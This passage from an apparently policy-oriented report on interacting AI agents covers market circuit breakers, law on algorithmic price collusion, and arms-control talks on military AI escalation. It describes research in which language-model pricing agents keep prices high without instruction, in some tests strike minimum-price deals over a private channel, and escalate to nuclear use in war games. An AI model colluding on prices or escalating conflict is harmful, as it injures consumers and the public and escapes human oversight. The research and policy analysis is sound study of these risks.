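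Pauses can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, price bands led to nearly 1,300 halts in about 470 securities. Many were funds that hold a basket of shares, and traders struggled to price a fund when some of its shares were not trading. The evidence that pauses help also comes partly from the exchanges that run them. When US futures fell sharply in December 2018, the Chicago exchange CME imposed several ten-second pauses and said afterwards that these had prevented "even harder" moves, according to investingLive's *CME says it intervened to prevent 'even harder' falls on equity futures* (2018). That is plausible, but it can't be tested because nobody knows how prices would have moved without the pauses.

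The market access rule would probably not have stopped the fund's sale in 2010, because the fund could afford the trade and meant to make it. The rule targets failures like the one at Knight Capital, a US trading firm. On 1 August 2012, old code on one of Knight's servers sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over 460 million dollars. The SEC fined Knight 12 million dollars in 2013, in the first case under the rule. Enforcement is the highest level of recognition, but this case concerned one firm's faulty system rather than interacting algorithms.

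Under the EU rules, a firm must check that its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages it has dealt with in the past six months. Its monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. Exchanges must offer test facilities that imitate real trading as closely as possible, including disorderly conditions. This requirement comes closer than any other rule to the joint tests that Hammond and colleagues want, but competitors' actual programs do not take part. A kill switch, which cancels all of a firm's orders, can remove a faulty program from the market, but if fifty firms use one in the same minute, the market loses its buyers, a weakness the Flash Crash had already exposed.

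### Why this crash led to rules

The harm from the crash was easy to see and measure because prices appeared on screens around the world, and anyone could compare a share's price at 2:50 with its price at 2:40. The exchanges used the same comparison to cancel the most extreme trades, which reversed part of the harm. The damage is harder to undo when an agent deletes a company's files. Slow harms, such as marketplace prices that stay slightly too high for years, are harder to notice because they cause no sudden change.

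The SEC and CFTC already had powers over the exchanges and brokers involved, so they could add to existing duties without waiting for a legislature to create an agency. Schapiro and Gensler (2010) noted in *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* that their staff had published preliminary findings twelve days after the crash. The European AI Office is the closest equivalent for AI agents, but it supervises the providers of the underlying models, and most businesses that run agents have no comparable supervisor.

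Good records also helped. All E-mini trading takes place on one electronic system, which logs the buyer's and seller's accounts for every trade. The regulator can see the accounts, while other traders see prices and quantities but no names. The shipping companies at the port could use the same arrangement to give their investigator complete logs without showing them to each other.

Complete logs helped investigators explain one half of the crash, but share trading was harder to investigate because shares trade on many exchanges, each with its own records. In 2012, as one of the reforms that followed the crash, the SEC ordered the exchanges and brokers to build a shared audit trail for the whole market.

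These conditions mostly fail for agents that meet on the open internet. The Hugging Face attack gave governments a visible event, but the open internet has no single system to pause, no common log, and no regulator with authority over every agent's owner. Agents on a platform with an operator are much closer to traders on an exchange. The port's booking system would have a record of every message, and it could reopen in an orderly way after a pause, as the E-mini market did. Regulators could borrow a good deal from finance for ports, marketplaces and payment networks, but much less for agents that meet by chance.

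### What financial authorities say about AI agents

Financial authorities have begun to ask whether the old rules, written for programs that follow fixed instructions, suit agents that plan and learn. In April 2025 the Bank of England's financial policy committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, warned that advanced AI models might learn that periods of stress are profitable and act to make them more likely. It also worried that models could facilitate collusion or other market manipulation without any person intending it, according to News Sniffer's *Bank of England says AI software could create market crisis for profit*, an archived press report.

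US law defines spoofing by the trader's intention to cancel an order, so if a program discovers a similar tactic by trial and error, prosecutors may have nobody to charge. EU law on market abuse relies more on the effect of the orders, so it would be easier to apply in such cases.

Parliament's Treasury Committee has also accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. In a letter published in April 2026, the Bank disagreed and said it was running scenarios and simulations, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

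In her speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, described experiments to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding, where many traders do the same thing at once. The Bank of England is running them with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. Breeden suggested that agents' goals might have to include public policy objectives, and that markets might need a kill switch to stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. She said trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly.

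Breeden also said that the Bank's frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, called this a potential shift, since the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were sufficient. But in the speech, Breeden said that more sophisticated governance "may be needed", and she announced no rule.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, consulted on draft guidance in June 2026. Its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that reliance on common models could make institutions behave alike and worsen a market panic. It adds that several agents may interact in unanticipated ways even without colluding. The collusion it describes is between agents that carry out cyberattacks or spread disinformation,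 not between trading agents that form a cartel. The FSB found little evidence that anyone was using generative AI for fully autonomous trading.

The consultation was open to anyone until 22 July. None of its seven questions was about interaction between agents, but one asked what risks the draft had missed. The FSB published the final guidance on 15 October and said it had strengthened the advice on agents partly because of the feedback, according to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The FSB now advises firms to set clear triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval. It also dropped a suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees".

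Human approval is a good safeguard against one agent's mistake but does little to prevent herding. Suppose ten banks use agents built on the same model, and all ten recommend selling the same bond on the same morning. A careful employee at each bank sees a reasonable recommendation and approves it, and the price falls as far as it would have if nobody had checked. Breeden thinks it is unrealistic to rely on a person to approve everything an agent does.

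IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, published a toolkit in May 2026 to help its members supervise AI, including agents, in capital markets. Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026) describes the tools as non-binding and non-prescriptive. IOSCO then began reviewing how firms govern their AI systems and keep records of them, and opened a survey to anyone until 26 June, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Publication of IOSCO AI Supervisory Toolkit and Industry Practices Review survey* (2026).

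None of these documents creates a binding duty. The FSB and IOSCO have given advice, and the Bank has analysed herding but not yet regulated it. The older rules still apply to AI agents, because price bands stop their orders just as they stop any other program's, and the EU's definition of algorithmic trading covers any computer algorithm that decides the details of an order. These rules offer less protection against agents that collude quietly within the bands. The law may change sooner for payments than for trading, because the UK Treasury plans to consult on how payment rules should adapt when agents make payments.

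## Algorithmic pricing cases as a precedent for collusion between AI agents

Programs that quietly keep prices high fall mainly under competition law, and competition authorities have dealt with pricing software since at least 2015. They have punished people who used software to run a cartel and made a supplier of shared pricing software change its product. But they have not settled how to treat separate programs that each learn not to compete.

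### How sellers can keep prices high without agreeing

Suppose two shops sell the same kettle, which costs each of them 6 dollars. Customers buy 100 kettles a week from whichever shop is cheaper, and split evenly if the prices match. If both shops charge 10 dollars, each sells 50 kettles and makes a profit of 200 dollars a week. A shop that drops its price to 9.99 sells all 100 and makes a profit of about 400. Suppose the other shop then sells at cost permanently, so that neither makes a profit after the first week.

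Undercutting therefore earns about 400 dollars once, while keeping the price at 10 earns 200 dollars a week. If the owner values a dollar next week at δ dollars now, and a dollar the week after at δ², the weekly earnings are worth 200 + 200δ + 200δ² + …, or 200/(1 − δ). This is at least 400 when δ is one half or more. The weight δ is below 1 partly because owners prefer to have money sooner and partly because the market might not last.

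As with the restaurant assistants that might meet again, the expectation of retaliation is enough to keep prices high, and the shops never have to communicate. High prices are harder to sustain with more sellers. Five shops that share the market at 10 dollars earn 80 dollars each, while a shop that undercuts the others still earns about 400, so the high price holds only if each shop gives next week's earnings a weight of at least 0.8.

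Faster repricing makes it easier to keep prices high. Suppose the kettle is a novelty, and there is a 60 per cent chance each week that customers lose interest for good. Each shop then gives next week's profit a weight of at most 0.4, and shops that change their prices weekly will undercut each other. If they change prices daily, the weight on the next day's profit is 0.4 to the power of one seventh, or about 0.88, and the high price holds. The owners are no more patient than before, but a price cut now wins one day of extra sales instead of seven, and software can reduce that to minutes.

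The calculation doesn't determine which price the shops will reach. A shared price of 7 dollars is as stable as one of 10, because the gain from undercutting and the loss from retaliation shrink together. Selling at cost is stable too. Economists have therefore had to let programs compete and see what prices they reach.

### Programs that learn by trial and error

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known experiment. It used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a score for every price it could charge after every combination of prices in the previous round. After each round, the program adjusts one score towards the profit it earned plus the profit it expects later. It chooses prices at random at first and does so less often over time. With two sellers and 15 possible prices, each program has 3,375 scores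 to learn (15 × 15 × 15).

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting. The sellers' profits ended up 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to what a monopolist would earn, although the programs could not communicate and had not been told to collude. With four sellers the figure was still 56 per cent. Prices might have stayed high because the programs had learned badly, so the researchers tested what kept them up. When one program cut its price, the other retaliated for a while, and then both raised their prices again. When the programs had no memory of past prices, or put little weight on later profit, prices fell close to the competitive level. Both results are consistent with the kettle calculation.

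The main objection is that the programs take too long to learn. A typical session took about 850,000 rounds to settle, which is roughly eight years at one price change every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that prices start to rise long before the learning is complete, and that a company could train its program in a simulation first. But when they paired trained programs with unfamiliar partners, the extra profit dropped from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent before it recovered.

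Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026) take the objection further in *Artificial Collusion*. Competitors would have to commit to the same algorithm, with the same settings, from the same moment, even though another pricing rule would beat it. They argue that this much synchronisation suggests an explicit cartel agreement. In their view, competition agencies have no reason yet to be very suspicious of pricing software, except where people use it to run a cartel or design it to collude. This is a convincing reply to the Q-learning experiments, but it applies less to other software, and data from German petrol stations suggest that some of that software does raise prices.

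### German petrol stations

Pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in Germany in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, compared stations that adopted it with those that did not. No public list of users exists, so they looked for abrupt changes in stations' behaviour, such as more frequent price changes or faster responses to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four such changes appeared within four weeks. About a fifth of stations qualified, mostly from the summer of 2017.

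A station might adopt software because its market was already changing, which would confuse cause and effect. To address this, the study predicted each station's adoption from the adoption rate across its brand, since head offices probably helped with the cost.

Clark and Ershov (2023), who co-wrote the study, report that adopting the software raised margins, the gap between the pump price and the station's costs, by about 15 per cent. Stations without a local competitor gained nothing, although software that merely predicted demand better should have helped them too. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them had adopted, and then by almost 40 per cent compared with markets where none had. In markets where every station had adopted, stations also became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but no more likely to follow a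 rise.

This is the best field evidence that pricing software can weaken competition, but the researchers inferred which stations used the software and could not tell whether neighbouring stations bought it from the same supplier. Clark and Ershov want authorities to settle this with a census of pricing software, and say they know of no direct evidence of wrongdoing by any company in the study. They also note that Germany, France and Spain require petrol prices to be public. Those rules help drivers compare prices, but they also let software track every rival's prices perfectly.

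### Agents built on language models

A language model is already trained, so it doesn't need 850,000 rounds of practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices against each other for 300 rounds. They told the agents in ordinary language to maximise long-run profit. Each agent saw the prices of the last 100 rounds and wrote notes for its next turn, but could communicate only through its prices.

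The researchers ran the game 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. One repeated the goal of long-run profit, and the other mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level. The first set led to profits close to a monopolist's, although no reasonable lawyer would have objected to its wording. When the researchers inserted sentences about avoiding price wars into an agent's notes, its next price rose by about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup, a small effect that shows the notes influenced the price.

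GPT-4 is now very old, so Fish and colleagues repeated the test in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model. The average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. The effect on profit was milder, with the sellers capturing about 43 per cent of the possible gain.

A market of two identical agents is still unrealistic. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the sellers, using agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1.

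| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| A patient agent and a short-sighted one | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's prices | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps adapting | 8% |
| A larger model and a smaller one, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
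| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most of this, though not the rise with three sellers, agrees with the kettle calculation, in which impatience and extra sellers both weaken the threat of retaliation. Differences between models gave no protection, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. These results give regulators only limited reason to hope that a variety of AI suppliers will keep markets competitive, since companies might buy different models and still give them the same goals and data.

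Instructions do not reliably prevent collusion between pricing agents. Fish and colleagues told agents that profit received sooner is always preferable, which in theory should have encouraged undercutting, but average prices hardly changed (1.685 instead of 1.689). Keppo and colleagues got competitive prices from pairs of agents with very short horizons, and also found that GPT-5-mini responded to an explicit instruction not to collude. In the *Institutional AI* market experiment, by contrast, a written ban brought no reliable improvement over 90 runs. Severe collusion occurred in half of the runs with no rules and in 5.6 per cent of runs where a separate program monitored the market and imposed published penalties.

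Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that how a company connects a model to its market affects prices as much as the model does. In their tests of older learning algorithms selling identical products, 20 of the 21 pairings that excluded one troublesome algorithm ended near the competitive price, which makes the Q-learning results look less general. Language-model agents that read the full history of rivals' prices and chose a new price every round kept prices high. Agents that worked from a summary and revised their plans every 25 rounds moved towards the competitive price. In some mixed markets, one agent held its price high while the other repeatedly undercut it slightly, and both prices stayed above cost.

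An audit of the model and its prompt would therefore miss much of what determines the price. Even the language of the instructions may matter. Neves and Bussmann (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for a Better Understanding of Algorithmic Collusion*, simulated two sellers in English and in Portuguese and found different outcomes, so a Brazilian authority shouldn't rely on tests in English.

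All of these studies of language models are simulations. Keppo and colleagues say that companies started using such agents too recently for much public data to exist, although Delta Air Lines has announced that it uses generative AI to set some domestic fares. The experiments are good evidence that agents can keep prices high without being told to. Researchers do not yet know how often this happens in real shops, where managers set limits and customers have other choices.

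### Where the law finds an agreement

The American Antitrust Institute (2025) points out that people use "algorithmic collusion" for several different things. Courts distinguish them mainly by whether any people or companies made an agreement.

*Cartels that use software* are the easiest to prosecute under existing law. In 2015 David Topkins pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing the prices of posters on Amazon's marketplace. He and other sellers had agreed on prices and then used pricing software to stick to them. The software made the cartel more efficient, but the crime was the agreement itself.

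Cases involving *suppliers that link rivals* are harder. Lawyers call this arrangement "hub and spoke" because each seller deals with the central supplier, not with the other sellers. Eturas ran an online booking system for Lithuanian travel agencies. In 2011 it sent them a message through the system announcing a cap on discounts, then changed the software to apply it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that a court could presume that agencies which knew of the message had taken part in the collusion, unless they had publicly distanced themselves, reported it or otherwise rebutted the presumption. Sending the message was not enough on its own to prove that an agency had read it.

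RealPage, an American company, sells software that recommends rents to large landlords, who supplied it with private data about their own buildings. Hovenkamp, an antitrust scholar, explains that this went beyond a lawful exchange of information because, according to the court that let tenants' claims go ahead in 2023, the landlords had agreed to set rents using their competitors' pooled data. The Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024 and announced a settlement in November 2025. Under the settlement, RealPage may no longer use rivals' private data when its software calculates a rent, and may train its models only on private data at least a year old. It also had to accept a monitor, but it paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing.

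In July 2026 the department reached another settlement with Willow Bridge, a property manager that had used the software. Hovenkamp notes that this one also restricts direct exchanges of pricing information between landlords.

Hotel guests in Las Vegas were less successful when they sued hotels that had licensed pricing software from a company called Cendyn. In 2025 a federal appeals court ruled against them in *Gibson v. Cendyn*. The hotels were free to reject the recommended prices, although they accepted them most of the time, and the guests had not shown that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data. Hovenkamp thinks the ruling is quite wrong. But the decision is narrower than it first looks, because by the time of the appeal the guests had dropped their claim that the hotels conspired with one another and were arguing only that the licences themselves restrained competition.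 It still makes it harder to treat companies' purchase of the same AI model as evidence of a cartel.

*Separate programs that learn not to compete* may raise prices without any agreement for a court to find. The main US statute, the Sherman Act, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, and Hovenkamp explains that each of these requires an agreement between independent parties. EU law also covers "concerted practices", which are looser than agreements but still require some contact between companies. A company may watch and respond to its rivals' prices, because competing usually involves doing so. Clark and Ershov conclude that in most countries a company that adopts pricing software on its own breaks no competition law, even if prices rise as a result.

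| Situation | Where the agreement lies | Example | Level of recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartel that uses software | Between the sellers | Topkins | Enforced |
| Supplier that links rivals | Between each seller and the supplier | Eturas, RealPage | Enforced, with mixed results in court |
| Separate programs that learn not to compete | Nowhere | None | Analysed |

Economists were already worried about this gap in the 1940s, when a few large firms could learn from experience to charge cartel prices. Courts have tolerated it partly because a judge can hardly order a company to ignore its competitors, and partly because people found tacit collusion hard to sustain. The experiments weaken only the second reason.

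### New laws in New York and California

Both states passed laws in October 2025. New York's applies only to housing and covers software that collects rents or lease terms from two or more landlords, processes them and recommends what to charge. In effect, the law treats landlords who knowingly or recklessly set rents based on these recommendations as having agreed not to compete. RealPage challenged the law in federal court the following month, arguing that it restricts speech.

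California's Assembly Bill 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers every industry. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any methodology that two or more persons use and that uses competitors' data to influence a price (quoted in Division of Petroleum Market Oversight, 2025). This definition might cover several shops' agents built on the same language model, if each agent reads its rivals' prices.

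But meeting the definition isn't illegal in itself. Gizmodo quotes the part of the law that bans using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a contract, trust or conspiracy. A separate clause, which Hovenkamp discusses, covers anyone who distributes one and coerces others into adopting its prices. Agents that separately drift towards high prices involve neither an agreement nor coercion. Hovenkamp thinks the coercion clause would have changed the result in the Las Vegas case, but that seems doubtful if the hotels really could ignore the recommendations.

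The most useful legal change for cases involving AI agents may be that plaintiffs suing under California's competition law no longer have to include in the complaint facts that tend to rule out independent action. More cases should therefore reach discovery, when companies have to hand over records, and those records may be the only way to learn why an agent chose a price.

An early test began in June 2026, when drivers sued Marathon, Circle K and other fuel retailers over their use of pricing software from Kalibrate. The plaintiffs call the software the "central nervous system" of a conspiracy, the Associated Press reports (Rico, 2026). According to the Daily Journal, the complaint alleges that stations using the software charged six cents a gallon more than others, and up to 30 cents more in areas where many stations used it. The alleged pattern resembles the one in Germany, where margins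 rose only where every local station had adopted pricing software.

Kalibrate's website, as quoted in TopGir's *Lawsuit claims AI was used to manipulate prices*, describes each retailer's AI as completely separate, with no shared data or models. If that is true, the case could depend on whether retailers can be liable for using the same supplier when it passes no information between them. The drivers have not proven their allegations, and they rely only on California law, as ArentFox Schiff's *California’s New Algorithmic Pricing Law Is Focus of Gas Station Antitrust Lawsuit* points out, so even a victory would not change the Sherman Act.

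### What competition authorities say

Keppo and colleagues quote a senior US Justice Department official who warned in 2025 of "fully automated cartels operating without any human involvement". The department's cases rest on a more cautious theory. As PYMNTS's *California Consumers Sue Gas Stations Over AI Price Fixing* explains, rivals who send their pricing decisions through one algorithm can form a hub-and-spoke conspiracy under this theory. It would not cover a cartel with no human involvement.

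The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a pricing algorithm like an employee or outside consultant working under a company's direction. A company cannot escape liability for illegal pricing by blaming the software. This settles who is responsible only once someone has shown that the pricing was illegal.

The OECD and several national bodies reported on pricing algorithms between 2017 and 2019, before companies could use language models to set prices. According to Clark and Ershov, the common view is that existing law can deal with companies that explicitly agree to collude through software. The reports mostly recommended waiting before acting on tacit collusion. A British government panel said in 2019 that the legal approach might need to change if more evidence appeared of algorithms coordinating by themselves. Germany's Monopolies Commission, an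 advisory body, suggested in 2018 that companies under investigation might eventually have to prove that their algorithms had not contributed to an infringement.

The petrol study and the language-model experiments are the sort of evidence those bodies were waiting for, though the British panel didn't say how much would be enough. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority is one of the regulators behind the DRCF's paper on agentic AI, which mentions multi-agent systems only in passing. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* argues that the wider debate focuses on shared data, although language-model agents may coordinate without it.

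### What carries over to AI agents

Calvano and colleagues point out that an authority can demand a pricing program and test it in a copy of the market, which is impossible with a human manager. Clark and Ershov suggest testing programs before they are used and flagging any that punish price cuts to keep prices high. Agents also leave written notes, but investigators are unlikely to find an admission of collusion in them. Of the 88,419 sentences that Fish and colleagues' agents wrote in their plans, only 239 mentioned a price war. Bichler and colleagues found that prices depend on how often an agent acts and what history it sees, so the authority's test would have to copy the whole setup, including the rivals' agents.

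**Remedies.** The RealPage settlement restricts data, and Keppo and colleagues present their experiment on unequal data as support for that approach. The experiment is an imperfect match, because it took data away from one seller while a settlement would probably limit everyone, and agents could still match public prices. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a closer model, the European Commission's 2016 case on container shipping. Shipping companies had been publicly announcing future price rises. The Commission imposed no fine, but the companies had to stop publishing intentions that did not bind them. An online marketplace could do something similar by delaying when sellers' agents see one another's prices.

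Regulators could also limit how often sellers change their prices. In the novelty kettle market, a rule that let shops change prices only once a week would have restored competition. Since 2011, however, Austria has limited only how often petrol stations may raise their prices. They can still cut prices at any time, so they can retaliate against a rival's price cut as quickly as before.

Leniency, one of the main ways authorities discover cartels, is poorly suited to collusion between AI agents. The first company to confess escapes punishment, as the truck maker MAN did when it avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros. But a company whose agent has learned to keep prices high may not know it has anything to confess. Idowu and colleagues suggest that platforms could instead reward agents that report collusion by others, though nobody has tried this in a real market.

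The liability of companies that use pricing algorithms carries over well to companies that use AI agents if people agreed on prices, and probably also if they knowingly let their agents do so. It is less clear what happens if agents strike a deal that no person knew about. In Anthropic's pricing test, the agents agreed on minimum prices once they had a private channel. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a forum post about simulated auctions, reports the same of models from every major developer.

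Hovenkamp writes that liability depends on what the human participants agreed to do. A reader commenting on his article asked whether the law can hold companies liable if they only tell their agents to maximise profit. The Commission's comparison with employees suggests that in Europe it could, because a company generally answers for what its staff agree with competitors, even if management did not know. American law also holds companies responsible for their employees, but extending that to software would require a court to accept that a program can agree to something. Neither approach helps if the agents exchange no messages.

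Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer can slightly change a sanctioned agent and release it under a new name, a difficulty that human cartels don't present. This adds to the familiar problem of tracing a result to a particular agent. Authorities would also have to define what agents may not do. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Aaron Roth as saying of his own research that "it's hard to figure out what to rule out". A ban on reading competitors' prices would stop agents from matching them, but it would also stop a new shop from finding out that it could undercut the old ones.

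### Whether warnings about AI agents shaped these rules

The timing makes it unlikely that research on cooperative AI influenced these cases and laws. Topkins and Eturas predate the field. Tenants had filed more than 20 lawsuits against RealPage by 2023, well before Hammond and colleagues published their report on multi-agent risks, and the New York and California laws respond to the kind of shared software those lawsuits were about. Economists and competition lawyers had argued long before that algorithmic collusion was a concern. The US Federal Trade Commission held a hearing that covered it in November 2018, and the British and Canadian competition authorities published papers on it the same year.

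Ideas seem to have moved mostly in the other direction. Idowu and colleagues take the Q-learning experiments as evidence for a risk that Hammond and colleagues had named, and borrow remedies from cartel enforcement. Campaigners can cite RealPage to show that authorities will act against software that coordinates prices. It is a weaker precedent for agents that learn separately, because neither the new state laws nor the settlements cover that problem, although competition authorities have discussed it since at least 2018.

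## Machine-speed military escalation in arms-control talks

No regulator has authority over two opposing armies, so governments have to use arms-control talks to address the risk that their AI systems will provoke each other into a conflict. They have discussed military AI at the United Nations, at a series of summits and in bilateral meetings. Most of what they have agreed concerns how people should control a single weapon or decision, and very little of it covers what should happen when two states' automated systems respond to each other.

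### How two automatic systems can escalate

Escalation is a sequence in which each side's response makes the other's next response more severe. People usually take hours or days to escalate a conflict, and someone may reconsider in that time. Two automated systems could exchange many moves before an officer has read the first alert.

Suppose two countries patrol a disputed strait with armed drones. Each has programmed its drones to answer a hostile move with one 1.2 times as severe, which the officers who chose the rule consider firm but moderate. On an invented severity scale, flying too close to a ship scores 1 and a missile strike on a ship scores 10. If a drone strays too close to a ship, the other side's reply scores 1.2, the answer to that scores 1.44, and the thirteenth reply is the first to score above 10. At two seconds per reply, the countries go from a stray drone to a missile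 strike in 26 seconds.

Testing either side alone would have revealed nothing wrong, as with the two advertisers' bidding agents. Hammond and colleagues would call the result a conflict, because both governments would have preferred to stop.

| Limit on the drones | What happens |
|---|---|
| None | Severity passes 10 after 26 seconds |
| Both sides' drones pause for ten minutes after the fifth reply | Severity stays at about 2.5 during the pause, but if nobody changes the rule, it passes 10 within 16 seconds of the restart |
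| An officer on one side approves each of its replies, taking two minutes each time | The same 13 replies take about 14 minutes and end in the same place, unless the officer orders a weaker reply |
| One side never goes above 3 | Severity settles at 3 for that side and 3.6 for the other |
| One side answers with 0.8 times the other's last move | Severity slowly falls |

The pause and the officer only give people more time, and the benefit depends on how they use it. An officer who sees a recommended reply, a countdown and little else will probably approve the reply. The cap works better in this example, and it works even if the other country refuses to adopt one. But the capped side always gives the weaker reply, which its commanders may find hard to accept.

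The model leaves out a lot. Severity has no real unit, and armed forces tend to escalate in jumps, since there are few steps between firing a warning shot and sinking a ship. Commanders can forbid their systems to fire without orders, drones run out, and a government can decide not to retaliate. The figure of 1.2 is an assumption. Severity would take 25 replies (50 seconds) to grow tenfold at 1.1 but only six at 1.5, and at 1 or below it would never grow. Nobody has measured this number for real forces, so the example shows why speed matters but not how likely such a war is.

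### False alarms that people stopped

Campaigners often cite cases in which a person prevented a nuclear war by recognizing a machine's warning as false. In November 1979, American screens showed a massive Soviet missile attack because a training scenario was running on a live warning computer. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which had detected no missiles. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged that a real attack would involve far more than five and reported a malfunction. The false alarm was caused by sunlight reflecting off clouds.

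These cases are good evidence for giving people the time and authority to doubt a machine. They are much weaker evidence about interacting systems, and they fail the one-agent test, because in each case one country's warning system made the mistake and the other country's computers were not involved.

The record also favours cases where human judgment worked, because a nuclear false alarm that people believed could have left nobody to discuss it. With conventional weapons, people have sometimes made the wrong decision. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking aircraft and shot it down, killing 290 people. The ship's combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew believed it was descending towards them. Human decisions are a useful safeguard, but not a reliable one when people have only a few minutes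 to decide.

There is no well-documented case in which two states' automated weapons escalated against each other without human decisions, so evidence on such escalation has to come from simulations.

### War games with people and language models

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, describe a war game in which people played the governments and commanded forces with many autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to unintended escalation, and the players had trouble using machines to signal restraint. This is one of the few studies to address speed directly, but it covers a single game, whose results depended on the judgement of the people who ran it.

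Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues later had language models make the decisions for eight fictional countries over 14 simulated days, in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). One model played all eight countries in each run, and a separate model described the consequences of their actions. Each day, the countries chose from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear strike. Runs began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis, and the researchers scored each action for severity.

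"Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making" tested five models in simulated conflicts. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and they tended to build up their arms even when the simulation began without a crisis. In rare cases a model launched nuclear weapons. The worst results came from a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, which armies would be unlikely to use. Chandler Smith, who worked on the study, later co-wrote the 2025 report on multi-agent risks.

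The models are now so old that the results are mainly of historical interest. The study also had no human players, so it couldn't show whether the models were more aggressive than people. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Human vs. Machine* with more than 200 national security experts, who worked in teams on a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed on strategy but often differed on particular actions. When a model simulated a team's discussion, the simulated experts agreed with one another far more than the real ones did.

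The best-known recent study is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games totalling 329 turns. In each turn, both players announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could be different. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon (a smaller one, meant for the battlefield) in 95 per cent of the games, but all-out nuclear war was rare. No model surrendered or made a concession, although the models sometimes reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in open-ended games but much less so under a deadline.

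The 95 per cent figure may partly reflect the design of the game. The stakes were extreme, the list of options included many nuclear steps, and the models had nothing to lose, but 21 games are too few to show how much the design mattered. The figure also does not mean that a language model would launch a real weapon, because no state is known to have given one that authority. The finding about deadlines may be more useful to officials, because it suggests that a test without time pressure could make a model look safer than it is.

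Another limitation of the language-model studies for arms control is that they don't test whether speed itself causes escalation, because each turn stands for days or a stage of a crisis. Like the replays of the night at the port, a better experiment would repeat the same crisis with and without delays between moves, and once against a scripted opponent that never reacted.

### The expert group on autonomous weapons

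The longest-running official talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its Group of Governmental Experts discusses lethal autonomous weapon systems, which campaigners call "killer robots". The group had a mandate to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to a UN record (2025).

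Outsiders can contribute to the group's work fairly easily. The 2026 session documents listed by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, include working papers from the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Human Flag Association, as well as from Egypt and Türkiye. Research institutes and campaigners also held events for delegates. The UN's disarmament research institute ran four workshops with realistic scenarios, each with questions about how the laws of war would apply.

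The March session emphasised human control, ethical standards and the protection of civilians (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). These concern what one side's weapon does to the people it is aimed at, so a researcher worried about escalation could have written a paper or proposed a scenario, but would have been working against the group's framing.

The group's draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (version of 18 December 2025), has the same focus. It covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention in those tasks, and it calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states should limit the duration and area of an operation and the number of attacks a system can carry out autonomously, and they should be able to deactivate the system in time. A system should not be able to change its mission significantly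 through machine learning without human involvement. The draft does not mention escalation or encounters between two sides' autonomous systems.

Some of these measures would still help. If each country in the strait limited its drones to three automatic replies in total, the exchange would stop after six replies, at a severity of about 3. But the limit would have to apply to the whole force, because a navy that allowed each of its 50 drones three replies would comply with a limit on each system and could still make 150. The draft also lets each state choose its own limit.

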